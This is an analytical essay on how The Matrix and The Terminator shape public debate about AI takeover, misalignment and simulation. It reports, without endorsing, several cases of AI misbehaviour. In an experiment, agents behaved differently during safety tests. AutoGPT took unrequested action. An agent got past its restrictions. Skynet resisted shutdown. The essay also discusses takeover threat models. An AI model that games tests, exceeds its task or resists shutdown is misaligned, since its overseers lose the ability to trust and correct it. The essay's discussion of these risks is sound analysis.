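# The Matrix in debates over AI risk, virtual reality and AI-made media

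## What The Matrix and The Terminator show, and what commentators take from them

Lana and Lilly Wachowski wrote and directed *The Matrix*, a science-fiction film released in March 1999. In it, intelligent machines have won a war against humanity. They keep people in pods and feed a computer simulation of ordinary life into their brains. Journalists, researchers and technologists have since used the film to argue about artificial intelligence (AI), including whether it might one day rule over people, about virtual reality (computer-made environments that surround the senses), and about the words, pictures and voices that AI now produces. They often discuss it alongside *The Terminator*, James Cameron's 1984 film in which a military computer network called Skynet tries to wipe out humanity.

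These arguments rely mostly on two pictures. In the captivity picture, from *The Matrix*, machines keep humans alive and confined and deceive them with a simulated world. In the extermination picture, from *The Terminator*, a military AI tries to kill humanity by open force. Both pictures simplify the films, and some of what they leave out matters later in this report.

### The two plots

Thomas Anderson, a programmer who hacks under the name Neo, thinks he lives in an ordinary city in 1999. Morpheus, who leads a small band of rebels, offers him two pills. The blue one will send him back to the life he knows and the red one will show him the truth. Neo takes the red pill and wakes in a pod in about the year 2199, with cables running into his body and countless other people in pods around him.

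In the Scraps from the Loft transcript of *The Matrix (1999)*, Morpheus gives a patchy account of how this came about. Humans created AI early in the twenty-first century, and a war followed. Nobody remembers which side struck first, but Morpheus is sure that humans blackened the sky to cut the machines off from sunlight. The machines won anyway, and now they grow people in fields. In the film, the machines keep people in pods to draw power from their bodies, an idea that the philosopher Nick Bostrom dismisses as "daft" in *Why Make a Matrix?*

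The Matrix is a simulation of the world at the end of the twentieth century. Morpheus says its purpose is "control." An earlier version contained no suffering, and it failed because people would not accept it. Programs called agents, which look like government men in dark suits, police the current version. An agent can take over the body of anyone still connected, so any passer-by could become an enemy. Morpheus adds that many of these people depend on the system so heavily that they would fight to protect it.

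A few people have left the simulation. They live on hovercraft or in Zion, the last human city, which is underground, and they go back in to recruit others and to fight. Life outside is cold and the food is bad. Cypher, one of the crew, is tired of it and agrees to betray Morpheus in exchange for a new life inside the simulation as somebody rich, with no memory of having left.

In *The Terminator*, the United States hands its defences to Skynet, which starts a nuclear war and then hunts the survivors with robots. By 2029 the human resistance is close to winning, so Skynet sends a robot assassin back to 1984 to kill the resistance leader's mother before she can conceive him. Most of the film is a chase. According to the BBC's *How 1984's The Terminator predicted our AI fears* (2024), the characters say "Skynet" only twice. The sequel, *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), gives a fuller history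 of Skynet.

### Five points of comparison

| | *The Matrix* | *The Terminator* and its sequel |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to humans | Machines grow them, feed them and keep them in pods | Skynet kills most of them and hunts the rest |
| Whether they know | Almost nobody does | Every survivor does |
| The machines' stated motive | Control of the humans they live off; Agent Smith adds disgust | Humans are a threat (1984); humans tried to switch Skynet off (1991) |
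| How visible the violence is | Hidden from nearly everyone inside | Missiles, ruins and robots in plain sight |
| What resistance means | Finding out that the world is false, then freeing others | Fighting Skynet, or preventing its creation |

The difference in what people know probably matters most for the later debates. Everyone in Skynet's future can tell that something has gone wrong, but the prisoners of the Matrix can't. Their simulated lives are also tolerable, so a viewer can wonder how badly off they are. Cypher, who has seen both worlds, prefers the simulated one. The film is therefore useful to people who worry about screens or chatbots and have no particular interest in robots.

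The two films also differ in what fighting back involves. The human side needs weapons and a leader in both, but in *The Matrix* a person also has to believe something very strange before joining. Morpheus's crew normally refuse to free anyone past a certain age because the mind has trouble letting go.

The table's contrast between captivity in *The Matrix* and extermination in *The Terminator* fits commentators' readings better than it fits the films themselves. The machines in *The Matrix* freely kill people they meet outside the pods, and the agents want the access codes to Zion's computers so that they can destroy the city. In *The Terminator*, Skynet keeps some survivors as slave labour.

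### What Skynet wants, and what Agent Smith wants

The first two Terminator films give Skynet different motives for attacking humanity. In The Terminator (1984), a soldier from the future explains that the network came to see all people as a threat, including those on its own side, and decided on extermination in a microsecond. In the sequel, Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997, learns rapidly and becomes self-aware on 29 August. Its operators panic and try to shut it down. Skynet then launches missiles at Russia, knowing that the Russian response will devastate the United States, and three billion people die in a day.

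The BBC points out that Skynet takes its programming too far in the first version but acts out of self-interest in the second. The two versions match a real disagreement about AI between people who imagine a machine rebelling and people who worry about careless instructions.

Agent Smith, the chief agent in *The Matrix*, gives a third sort of reason. He tells his prisoner Morpheus that mammals settle into a balance with their surroundings, but humans multiply until they have used up every resource and then move on, as a virus does. "You are a plague, and we are the cure." Skynet in 1997 is responding to an attempt to shut it down, whereas Smith is judging a species that lost its war long ago, in a world that machines now run almost entirely. His judgment is hard to square with the pods, where the machines farm humans instead of wiping them out.

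Shortly afterwards Smith sends the other agents out of the room and confides to Morpheus that he hates the simulation, especially its smell, and wants to get out. Once Zion falls he will have no more work to do in the simulation, so he needs the codes.

Two terms from AI safety research help to sort these motives. *Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues goals that differ from what its makers or users intended. Suppose a woman with four hundred unread emails asks an AI assistant to get the number down to zero. She wants the emails answered, but the assistant marks them all as read. It has done exactly what she typed, without any ill will. The BBC makes the same point with the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, which follows its orders until they end in disaster.

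*Instrumental convergence* is the tendency of very different goals to be served by the same means, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. A woman who hopes to open a bakery and a man who hopes to sail round the world both need to save money and stay healthy. Similarly, an AI system with a long task will not finish it if somebody turns the system off, whatever the task is and whether or not the system has any feelings about being off.

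The Skynet of 1984 looks like misalignment, because its makers wanted a defence against one enemy and got a machine that treated everyone as the enemy. The Skynet of 1991 comes closer to instrumental convergence, although the film ties its behaviour to self-awareness, which the concept does not require. Smith's plague speech illustrates neither, and an engineer could learn nothing from it about what to build differently. His wish for the codes fits instrumental convergence better, since the codes and the fall of Zion are only means to his exit. So does the farming of humans, which Morpheus describes as a matter of resources. Which concept a film seems to illustrate therefore depends on which speech a commentator quotes.

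### How a film becomes a frame

A *frame* is a storyline that shapes what people think an issue is about, and so which questions they ask. If a town plans a bypass, for example, the local paper could cover it as a story about jobs or about an old wood without printing anything false. Readers of the first story will ask how many jobs are at stake, and readers of the second will ask which trees are.

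Films can influence which questions people ask about AI. A reader who thinks of Skynet from The Terminator is likely to ask who would win, whether anyone could shut it down, and why the army had it. A reader who thinks of the pods in The Matrix is more likely to ask how anyone would know they were in a simulation, who runs it, and whether people would leave if they could. Both films are less likely to prompt other questions, such as what goal the designers gave the system.

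Sam Altman, the head of ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, complained in December 2023 that in the company's early days "every article about us used the same Terminator photo", as quoted in Reason's *The Terminator* (2024). Altman also granted that the greatest science-fiction stories he knew were about AIs going rogue. Fran Drescher, then president of the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA, invoked *The Matrix* at the union's awards in early 2024, warning that AI would "entrap us in a matrix where none of us know what's real". The photo and the warning lead audiences to expect different kinds of trouble, though neither is much of a forecast.

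### Which parts commentators used, and when

The first wave of commentary, from the film's release to about 2005, treated the machine takeover and the simulation as separate subjects. In October 1999 Salon's *Professor cyborg* used the film to introduce Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading who thought that machines might really end up in charge. Philosophers were more interested in the simulation. Warner Bros.'s *Philosophy and The Matrix* (2003), on the film's own website, presented an essay by Warwick alongside one about a benevolent Matrix, which people might sensibly enter if conditions on Earth were bad enough. Glenn Yeffeth's collection *Taking the Red Pill* (2003) discusses whether Cypher was right. Oxford University Press published Warwick's piece, *The Matrix: Our Future?* (2005), in a book of philosophers' essays.

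In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, used the pods and the robot armies as his example of a bad place to begin a discussion.

After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, people debating AI returned to the pills and the illusion from *The Matrix*. The historian Yuval Harari and the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin titled their 2023 New York Times essay *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, and added that the blue pills had run out.

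Both films had anniversaries in 2024, and commentators drew on a wider range of material from them. For the twenty-fifth anniversary of *The Matrix*, the Los Angeles Times article *The movies went soft on AI* (2024) focused on Agent Smith's dullness. Arnold Schwarzenegger had tried to make the Terminator as unlike a human being as possible, while Smith could pass for anyone in Neo's office. The article ends by presenting AI as a weapon that companies use against workers, with Smith in his suit as its symbol. In the Wall Street Journal, Rabbi Meir Soloveichik's *25 Years Later, We're All Trapped in 'The Matrix'* (2024) connects the film's prison with Plato's cave, whose inmates take shadows for the world, and with lives lived on screens. His examples of escape are modest, namely Sabbath tables without devices and seminars without laptops. In October, for the fortieth anniversary of *The Terminator*,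 the BBC examined Skynet's motives. In the same month, a scholarly article by Sarah Baker, *Uncertainties and ambivalence surrounding AI* (2024), placed both films in a longer line of stories about AI as threat or saviour.

Much of the 2026 coverage focused on machines from other films. An Associated Press list, which the South China Morning Post published as *8 Hollywood films where AI is front and centre* (2026), includes *The Terminator* and *Wall-E* but not *The Matrix*. In September, Marc Rivers, Elissa Nadworny and colleagues at the American broadcaster NPR discussed cinema's killer AIs in a radio segment, *Cineplexity* (2026). Alejandro Rojas, in *Forget Skynet* (2026), preferred HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, arguing that an AI that fails to understand people may be more dangerous than one that turns on them. Martín Nicolás Parolari did write about *The Matrix*,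 in *Matrix parecía contar la rebelión de unas máquinas* (2026), but he left out the war and took the film's point to be that a perfect prison needs no bars if life inside is comfortable.

Humanity's lost war with the machines mattered a good deal to Warwick in 1999 but hardly at all to Soloveichik or Parolari. Commentators' interest in the simulation has lasted longer than their interest in the war, though a couple of dozen articles and essays cannot prove a trend.

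People who use the film in argument hold roughly four views of it. Some think it a fair warning that humans could build machines smarter than themselves and lose control of them. Others, including many who worry about misalignment, think it misidentifies the danger, since an AI could do terrible harm without hating anyone or wanting slaves. Critics of chatbots and of synthetic media (text, images, sound or video generated by AI) think the film applies better to machine-made illusion than to killer robots. People who build or write about virtual reality treat the Matrix as a picture of what the technology should become or what it should avoid.

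## The view that the film is a fair warning about machine rule

Kevin Warwick told readers of Times Higher Education, before *The Matrix* reached cinemas, to prepare for "a life of slavery, with human farms and maybe even human pets" once machines matched human intelligence. He can't have taken the farms from the film, so he could treat it as a dramatisation of his own forecast when it came out. In October 1999 he told Salon that machine brains would equal human ones in 20 to 30 years. A date between 2019 and 2029 looks much less eccentric now than it did then.

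### Warwick's route to the pods

Warwick's *The Matrix: Our Future?* gives the reasoning in full. Philosophers, he complains, assume that AI developers want a machine roughly as clever as a person. Most developers actually want machines for the things that machines do better, such as remembering, calculating and sensing X-rays or infrared. Warwick thinks their biggest advantage is communication, since they can exchange signals electronically while people have to talk. He then gets from clever machines to human batteries in about six steps:

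1. Humans build a sentient robot, which builds others more capable than itself. Humans have no equivalent, because they can only produce more humans.
2. The new machines almost surely have values very different from human ones.
3. People can't bargain with them. A robot has about as much reason to obey a human as a human has to obey a cow.
4. Humans fight anyway, as a last gasp, and block out the sun to cut off the machines' energy.
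5. The machines win and put the losers to use. Warwick had earlier imagined slave labourers, but he finds the film's batteries a "much sweeter solution".
6. Slaves cause trouble, so the machines feed each brain a reality that keeps its owner content.

The argument depends mainly on its first three steps, which would hold even if the film didn't exist. They don't require sentience either, since a machine with no inner life could design a better machine, and its goals could clash with ours. The fourth step follows the plot closely, though Warwick points out that humans have already damaged the atmosphere. The fifth is the hardest to believe, because it is unclear why such capable machines would need people.

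Warwick also answers the objection that you can always switch a machine off, which he writes that someone raises with a chuckle nine times out of ten. He asks them to try it with the internet. Anyone can unplug one computer, but too many people and machines depend on the whole network for anybody to shut it down. In the Times Higher Education article, Warwick had similarly argued that a country that turns off its own weapons systems leaves itself open to the other side.

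The argument about dependence seems to me the best part of Warwick's case, because it doesn't require the machines to be malicious. A hospital that runs its records, drug orders and door locks on one network can't turn the network off for an afternoon when it starts behaving oddly. Such dependence makes control harder, although it doesn't prove that people have lost control permanently.

Oddly for somebody giving a warning, Warwick then asks to be let into the Matrix. In 1998 he had a chip in his arm that allowed a computer to track him around his building, open doors for him and greet him with "Hello", and he enjoyed it. He asks why anyone would choose a hard and dangerous life outside the Matrix over a pleasant one inside. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted, and argued that many of us would refuse to plug in for life because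 we want to do things, not merely feel as if we were doing them. Warwick disagrees completely, citing experiments in which rats and chimpanzees pressed a button that stimulated the pleasure centres of their brains, and kept pressing until some starved. By the end he wants to "clamp down on the party-pooper Neos of this world".

In *Philosophers Explore The Matrix*, a review of the book that reprinted Warwick's essay, Hazlett (2006) called the argument from the rats "the sort of reasoning undergraduates need help avoiding". The criticism is harsh but fair, because a rat that starves at a lever shows only how strongly it was drawn to the lever, not whether its life went well. Warwick also makes the bargain more attractive than the film does, since his machines give each person a world to suit them, whereas the film's machines put everyone in the same one.

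His position had shifted, too. In 1999 he told Salon that humans would be "crazy and stupid" to give machines power over how the world operates, and he presented brain implants as a defence in "a race against time". In the later essay, implants are instead the way into a world like the film's, and he promised a brain port like the one in the film within a decade at most. Around twenty years later, Rizwan Virk's 2024 anniversary commentary for CNN, which ABC17 News carried, described a trial in which a quadriplegic man played video games through a brain chip. That is impressive, but the chip reads signals from the brain, while the film's port feeds a whole world into it.

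### "Yes. That is for real."

A better-known defence of film comparisons is about *The Terminator*. In 2022 a writer who posts as skluug published *AI Risk is like Terminator; Stop Saying It's Not* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to work out how to do the most good. The writer, who admits at the start to having "zero relevant expertise", criticises people who worry about AI catastrophe for repeatedly assuring journalists that the danger is nothing like the films.

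The main example is a 2021 podcast in which the journalist Matt Yglesias played a clip from *Terminator 2* and asked Kelsey Piper, a reporter who covers AI risk, whether the threat was real. Piper replied that AI risk didn't look much like *Terminator*, and that stories about robots that loathe humanity had damaged the cause. Skluug would have said yes, except about the time travel.

The argument's two premises are that people may eventually create AI more powerful than themselves and that this AI may not share their goals. Skluug thinks these premises explain both why rogue AI makes a believable film plot and why it might cause a real catastrophe. A listener who has seen the film already understands the main idea, so an expert who begins by dismissing the film makes that person feel stupid for having understood.

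Both premises contain the word "may", so they establish only a possibility. That is enough to answer Yglesias, but not to work out how likely the catastrophe is or how much a government should spend on preventing it. The film doesn't make the premises more likely to be true, and for most of the post skluug doesn't claim that it does. Near the end, however, skluug suggests that people write stories about AI turning on humanity because AI might really do so. The stories are weak evidence of that, since people also write stories about ghosts.

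Skluug offers some evidence that films can help a cause. The philosopher Toby Ord has described how a comet struck Jupiter, two asteroid films followed, and efforts to guard against asteroids won lasting support from both American parties. But the comet came first and was in the news, so it is hard to tell how much the films contributed. Skluug acknowledges that Ord was not optimistic about repeating this success for other catastrophes.

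Most of the post responds to objections to the comparison. The most common objection is that real AI would not hate anyone. Skluug replies that Skynet doesn't either, since in both films it attacks to protect itself. Another is that the film leaves out superintelligence, meaning an AI far cleverer than any human. Skynet does nothing very ingenious, and the humans get a roughly fair fight. Skluug accepts this and concludes that real AI risk would be "worse than Terminator".

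Dylan Matthews made a third complaint, writing in Vox that an AI disaster would be creepier than the film. Matthews based this on the AI researcher Paul Christiano's description of AI systems that seek "influence", which Matthews took to mean influence over people's minds. Christiano replied that control of the military was a central example. Someone who was evidently Matthews accepted this graciously in a comment under skluug's post and admitted to not having seen *Terminator* in a while.

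### How much of this carries over to The Matrix

Skluug doesn't extend the defence to *The Matrix*, and suggests that people who complain about hateful machines in *The Terminator* may have confused it with *The Matrix*, where an AI does call humanity a plague. Anyone who wants to use *The Matrix* as a warning therefore has to check whether the argument applies to it.

*The Matrix* fits both premises well. It is arguably the better illustration of the premise about power, because its machines have already won. It fits the premise about goals because the machines want energy and control, while the people in the pods would presumably want something else. Skluug's remark is right about Agent Smith's speech, but the speech is one program's outburst, and the machines would have the same use for the pods without it.

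The film's alarm carries over less well to AI risk. Skluug thinks comparing AI risk to *The Terminator*, in which humanity is almost wiped out, is a great way to convey how much it matters. Extermination is obviously bad, but it is less obvious that captivity in a pleasant simulation is, and Warwick volunteered for it. The philosopher Iakovos Vasiliou, whose essay appeared alongside Warwick's, thinks most of us would prefer life in the Matrix if it involved no enslavement or deception. Even the heroes would have good reason to go back in after freeing everybody, since the world outside is dark and the only food is porridge.

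Anyone who uses the film as a warning needs a third premise, that rule by machines is bad even for people who are comfortable under it. Hazlett reports that the philosopher James Pryor argues in the same book that life in the Matrix is undesirable because it lacks political freedom. I find this more persuasive than the complaint that pleasures in the Matrix, such as eating steak, are fake. People in the Matrix can choose their jobs, spouses and meals, but they have no say in who runs their world or why. The machines scrapped the first version of the simulation without consulting the people in it. Vasiliou reaches a similar conclusion, that people want to control the Matrix themselves.

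The film also gives little detail about how the takeover happened, which a warning ought to cover. *The Animatrix* (2003), a set of animated companion films, fills in the history, and Afifi-Sabet (2024) retells it in *As 'The Matrix' turns 25, the chilling artificial intelligence (AI) projection*, for the technology site TechRadar Pro. The machines withdraw and build their own city, human economies begin to fail, and humans attack the city with nuclear weapons to regain control. In this account, not attacking the machines is at least as good a lesson as not building them.

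### What the press takes from the film

Journalists who bring up *The Matrix* as a warning often start with machine rule and move on to other concerns. In *What the Best Sci-Fi Franchise of the Century Got Right (and Wrong)*, Caddy (2023) asked Peter Park, an AI safety researcher at MIT, whether the trilogy had been right. Park said people should "absolutely be worried" about failing to control advanced AI. He cited AutoGPT, an early system that could carry out tasks on its own, which researched tax-avoidance schemes as instructed and then alerted the British tax authority without being told to. He also described an experiment in which researchers tried to eliminate any AI agents that copied themselves too fast, and the agents came to copy slowly during tests and quickly afterwards.

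These claims about AI would mean the same without *The Matrix*, and they describe something far short of machine rule. The second is more troubling because it shows how a safety test can end up favouring whatever passes it. If a test removes the agents that copy quickly while someone is watching, the ones that slow down for the test will remain, even without any plotting.

Caddy's other experts talked about the people and companies behind AI instead of machine rule. Debra Benita Shaw of the University of East London pointed to Kenyan workers who, according to Time, earned $2 an hour for filtering toxic text for OpenAI, and said that on exploited labour "The Matrix was spot on". But a company was exploiting those workers, whereas in the film machines exploit people. Beth Singler, who studies religion and technology at the University of Zurich, said more directly that very rich people and states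 decide how AI will shape our lives, and that we miss this when we treat the AI as a new person.

The Los Angeles Times anniversary essay shifts its focus in a similar way. It credits the film with making opposition to AI "a moral imperative" and regrets that later stories, such as *A.I.* and *Her*, encouraged audiences to sympathise with the machines, but it ends with concern about what employers do with AI. That may well be the more urgent problem, but if employers are still giving the orders, the machines have not taken over, so evidence for one problem is not evidence for the other. The essay also quotes Fran Drescher's remark in a speech that dystopian stories can become self-fulfilling prophecies, which is hard to reconcile with any use of the film as a warning.

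Afifi-Sabet comes closest to arguing that the film's future might arrive. The article collects forecasts of artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking: 2027 from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, 2029 from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and "five years away" from Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia. None of those dates has passed. If the forecasts are right, they support skluug's first premise but not the second, because the date when powerful AI arrives doesn't indicate what goals it will have.

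Afifi-Sabet then turns to social media, where "Our energy isn't harvested, but our data is". This comparison borrows the film's mood. A company that records which videos people watch may harm them, but it hasn't defeated them in a war, as the film's machines did.

By September 2026, the press had more recent events to react to. On 20 September, Rivers and colleagues at NPR ran a radio segment whose title said that the AI apocalypse "feels closer than ever" and that Hollywood saw it coming. The first claim is about how people feel, while the second needs an explanation of what Hollywood foresaw, since the films differ on whether the machines would rather kill humans or keep them alive.

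Three days later InternetUA's *Наскільки ймовірними є сценарії «Термінатора» чи «Матриці»* (2026), a Ukrainian article on how likely the two films' scenarios are, opened with the same fear but argued against it. After describing an AI agent that had got past its restrictions in August, it cited *Could AI really kill all humans?*, an article in The Conversation by Alessandro Di Nuovo and Samuele Vinanzi, two roboticists in Sheffield. They think most such scenarios fail because the AI would lack physical access, and they advise keeping an eye on people. An AI can't make a deadly virus without people handling the laboratory equipment, and the controls of a nuclear plant are usually cut off from the internet. Even Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iran's Natanz plant in 2010, got in because somebody plugged in a memory stick.

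InternetUA closes with Cypher, whose preference for a pleasant illusion might one day prove prophetic. He is a stronger example than the article recognizes, because the agents can't get to Morpheus until they recruit Cypher over a steak dinner. Needing a human accomplice is a real obstacle for an AI, but its chances of overcoming it depend partly on what it can offer and how many people would accept.

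### The worry about sounding silly

Skluug suspects that most experts who reject the comparison between AI risk and *The Terminator* care little about Skynet's motives. On Skluug's account, they reject it because they know that people find the film silly and don't want people to find AI risk silly too.

Skluug has two replies. The first is that denying the likeness to *The Terminator* is dishonest. Speakers should ask whether a statement is true before asking how people will react to it, and if the likeness is real, denying it misleads people. Skluug attributes the denial to motivated reasoning rather than deliberate lying. The second reply is that the denial is short-sighted. People find the film silly largely because a machine tries to exterminate humanity, which is what the expert is about to describe. A listener who hears "it's nothing like *The Terminator*", followed by an account of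 machines killing everyone, will wonder whether they have misunderstood or whether the speaker is hiding something. Skluug thinks it would be better to admit with good humour that the idea sounds crazy, and then stand by it.

The reply works less well for *The Matrix* because the likeness it depends on is weaker. An expert can truthfully say that AI will not farm people for electricity. But if the same expert thinks that people might build machines they can't control and end up living on the machines' terms, answering only "no" leaves out the part of the film that the expert finds plausible.

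## The view that deliberate enslavement is the wrong picture of misaligned AI

In his 2007 essay on fictional evidence, Eliezer Yudkowsky reports that when he brings up advanced AI, more than half the time the first thing he hears about is *The Matrix*, *The Terminator* or Isaac Asimov's robots. When people ask whether he means something like *The Matrix*, he replies, "Well, no, not exactly." He thinks misaligned AI could be catastrophic, and that the film makes the danger harder to think about.

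### What goes wrong when a film starts the discussion

Yudkowsky describes an error he calls generalising from *fictional evidence*, in which people treat invented events as cases that bear on what will happen. In his example, one person says, "Suppose we build a very smart AI," and another objects that this led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*. The second person doesn't believe the film but still treats it as a historical case. Yudkowsky grants that hardly anyone mistakes a film for a prophecy, since people who had watched the Terminator films did not hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997.

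Storytellers pick events for reasons that have little to do with likelihood. Yudkowsky quotes Nick Bostrom, who asked in 2002 when anyone had last seen a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct, with no warning and no other civilisation to replace it. Bostrom thought this might be much more probable than human heroes beating an army of robots, but "it wouldn't be much fun to watch". He called this distortion a good-story bias, and suggested correcting for it by giving more credence to boring scenarios and less to dramatic ones. The pods look like a product of this bias, because a film about life after a machine takeover needs living humans, so its writers have to give the machines a reason to keep them.

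Even a very conscientious novelist can't write the way a forecaster does, because the events in a story don't come with probabilities. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody in which the hero creeps through an alien spacecraft holding a weapon that is a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% and a black discus with 45%, and there is a fair chance that the hero is somebody else. A forecaster can say "I don't know" when asked what is behind a door, but a novelist has to put something there, even if the character doesn't know what it is.

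Yudkowsky also thinks that whoever sets the terms of a debate has nearly settled it. A gun lobbyist wouldn't agree to be introduced as a "shooting freak", and he sees no reason to let scriptwriters frame discussions of AI in a similarly loaded way, even by accident. People who begin with *The Matrix* picture humans against AI, and ask who will win and who should. They are less likely to ask how many kinds of mind an AI could have, how much depends on the way people first build it, or whether anyone can predict something smarter than themselves. Journalists used to ask Yudkowsky whether the future would be like *2001* or like *A.I.*, and anyone who picks one accepts the assumption that it will be like one of the two films.

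This complaint seems to fit *The Terminator* better than *The Matrix*. Yudkowsky writes that *The Matrix* brings to mind "marching robot armies defeating humans after a long struggle", but the 1999 film does not show such a war. Morpheus summarizes the war in a few sentences, and for the first half-hour the main puzzle is what is real. The conflict between humans and machines becomes the main story once Neo has left his pod.

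The political scientist Daniel Drezner explains the habit more kindly in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*. Drezner points out that people, including experts, understand new problems through whatever examples come easily to mind, and that history has very few examples of a new technology threatening to end the world. Drezner is surprised only that *The Terminator* doesn't come up more often. This explains the habit but doesn't make the films better evidence. A comment under Yudkowsky's essay goes further and defends reading science fiction, on the grounds that people who read none assume the future will be the present with jetpacks and silver jumpsuits. Someone who knows many invented futures may be less attached to the one in *The Matrix*.

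### The "100-bit proposition"

Yudkowsky's most technical objection is that anyone who opens by asking whether AIs will put people into capsules is jumping to "a 100-bit proposition" without the 98 bits of evidence needed to single it out. Bits here measure how improbable a claim is before any evidence comes in. A one-bit claim has a 1 in 2 chance of being true, a two-bit claim has a 1 in 4 chance, and a 100-bit claim has a chance of about 1 in 1.3 × 10^30. Each bit of evidence doubles the odds.

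A smaller example is easier to follow. Suppose the film's future comes down to ten yes-or-no details:

1. People build machines that outclass them.
2. The machines' goals conflict with human goals.
3. The machines take control.
4. They keep humans alive.
5. They do this because they need something from human bodies.
6. They confine the humans in capsules.
7. They feed the humans' brains a simulated world.
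8. Everybody shares one simulation.
9. It copies the end of the twentieth century.
10. A few people get out and fight back.

If each detail has even odds and none affects any other, the chance that all ten are true is (½)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, which is 10 bits. Overwhelming evidence that an AI takeover is coming would settle the first three details but leave the chance of the other seven at 1 in 128. So a person who is certain of a takeover should still give the film's version a chance of less than 1%.

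The same reasoning explains why Yudkowsky writes of 98 bits. That much evidence would bring a 100-bit claim up to odds of about 1 to 4, or a 20% chance, which makes it well worth discussing. Seven more bits would make it 32 to 1 in favour. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed just to make the claim worth discussing, and a debate that opens with "*The Matrix*: yes or no?" has skipped that step. Yudkowsky doesn't derive the figure of 100, which would depend on how finely one described the film.

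### Where the sum goes wrong

Simply multiplying the chances of several details works only if the details are independent. Fallacy Files' *The Independence Fallacy* illustrates this with a pack of cards. The chance of drawing an ace is 1 in 13, but once an ace has been removed, the chance of drawing another is only 1 in 17. The right method is to multiply the chance of each detail *given* the details before it.

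The details of *The Matrix* depend on each other. Machines that needed human bodies would very probably confine them, and prisoners who think they are somewhere else give less trouble. Suppose that details 6 and 7 each have a probability of nine in ten once detail 5 is true. If a takeover is certain, the chance of the film's version is then about 1 in 40 instead of 1 in 128, which is about three times higher but still low.

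Yudkowsky later criticised this kind of calculation himself. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, after listing six hurdles and giving Trump a 50% chance of clearing each. Once Trump had cleared four, Silver's method implied a 25% chance, while prediction-market prices implied 74%. Yudkowsky named the error the *multiple-stage fallacy*. People who make it forget that success at one stage should change their estimate for the next, and they often overlook other routes to the same result. They also favour middling probabilities, so a long enough list can make anything look impossible. Yudkowsky had cited Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chances of reviving frozen bodies as an especially bad case. Kaufman replied that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier stages. The method may be sound when used carefully,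 but the ten-detail calculation, which gives each detail even odds, is a fairly crude use of it.

Dependence can also lower the probability. Machines able to defeat humanity would presumably have better sources of power than human bodies, so even odds for detail 5 look far too high. If detail 5 is given a probability of 1 in 100 and the other numbers stay the same, the probability of the film's version falls to about 1 in 2,000, even assuming that a takeover is certain. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether the machines would have any use for people.

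This arithmetic is not a problem for a speaker who means only the broad claim. Many people who say "like *The Matrix*" mean only the first three details, much as skluug did when defending the comparison with *The Terminator*. At even odds for each detail, that is a three-bit claim, and a listener can ask which claim the speaker means. Yudkowsky's worry about framing still applies, because the listener may picture the pods anyway.

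### Contempt and indifference

Critics who say the film misdescribes misaligned AI may be objecting to its portrayal of machines that despise people, have a use for them, or plan against them. These objections need separate answers, since a machine could have any two of these features without the third.

The machines' contempt for humans is the easiest part of the picture to give up. Skluug quotes Yudkowsky telling the podcaster Sam Harris in 2018 that nobody sensible expects computer chips to acquire "a terminal desire to do un-nice things to humans", meaning a wish to harm people for its own sake. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers, attributes the idea of hostile machines to a human bias, the expectation that an AI will develop emotions such as malice without any cause. Eden sees the danger in indifference. "We farm pigs in cramped cages because we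 like bacon," Eden writes, not out of any wish to enslave the species. Hunters wiped out the sea mink without setting out to exterminate it, and road builders don't hesitate to destroy an anthill.

The pigs are an awkward example for a critic of *The Matrix*, because a pig farm is close to how Morpheus describes the pods. A cleverer species confines less clever animals for their bodies and bears them no ill will. Indifference also doesn't rule out deliberate harm. In a podcast remark that appears in Briefly's *Forget woke chatbots*, Yudkowsky warned that something very powerful and indifferent to you tends to wipe you out "on purpose or as a side effect".

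Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, made a similar point in September 2026. Ma (2026) reports in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* that Hinton thinks AI systems care mainly about achieving "whatever goal you give them", and may derive subgoals that lead them to want people gone. Such systems may want to be rid of humanity, as Smith does, but only because people are in the way of another goal.

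Some writers think even this assumes too much. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) suggests that tales of AI developing a will to survive and seizing resources reveal more about people than about language models. That disagreement is about how AI systems behave, so setting aside Smith's speech in the film does not settle it.

### A use for human bodies

A singularity is the point at which an intelligence far beyond the human level transforms history, and Eden calls the versions in popular films "pulp". Serious accounts of the singularity are hypotheses open to argument. The pulp version retells the old tale of the Golem with an army of robots. Eden's examples are Skynet's killer robots and the human farms of *The Matrix*, with their "highly unlikely purpose of generating electricity". Eden adds in a footnote that a human body generates about as much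 electricity as a potato and costs much more to farm.

The comparison to a potato understates how much energy the human body gives off, which is roughly 100 watts of heat at rest. But that energy comes from food, and machines would get more energy by burning the food directly. Morpheus also says the machines have a form of fusion, so they would need little power from humans.

Eden's concern is partly practical, because critics of the singularity often attack the plots of films and believe they have refuted the hypotheses. Some have attributed these plots to researchers who had taken care to reject them. The human batteries in *The Matrix* make this mistake easy, since they are the part of the film that anyone with school physics can refute.

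A stronger objection is that an advanced AI would have no use for people, as batteries or anything else. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. On the book's website, *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* responds to the hope that AI would keep people because they are useful. In chess, a human and an AI working together beat a human alone but lose to an AI alone. Doctors who combine their own judgement with an AI's often do worse than the AI alone. If an AI wanted a variety of opinions, it could design a variety of AI minds, which would use far less energy than people do. Yudkowsky and Soares think that optimists start from a pleasant outcome and then look for reasons an AI might want it. The makers of *The Matrix* worked in much the same way, but started from an unpleasant outcome.

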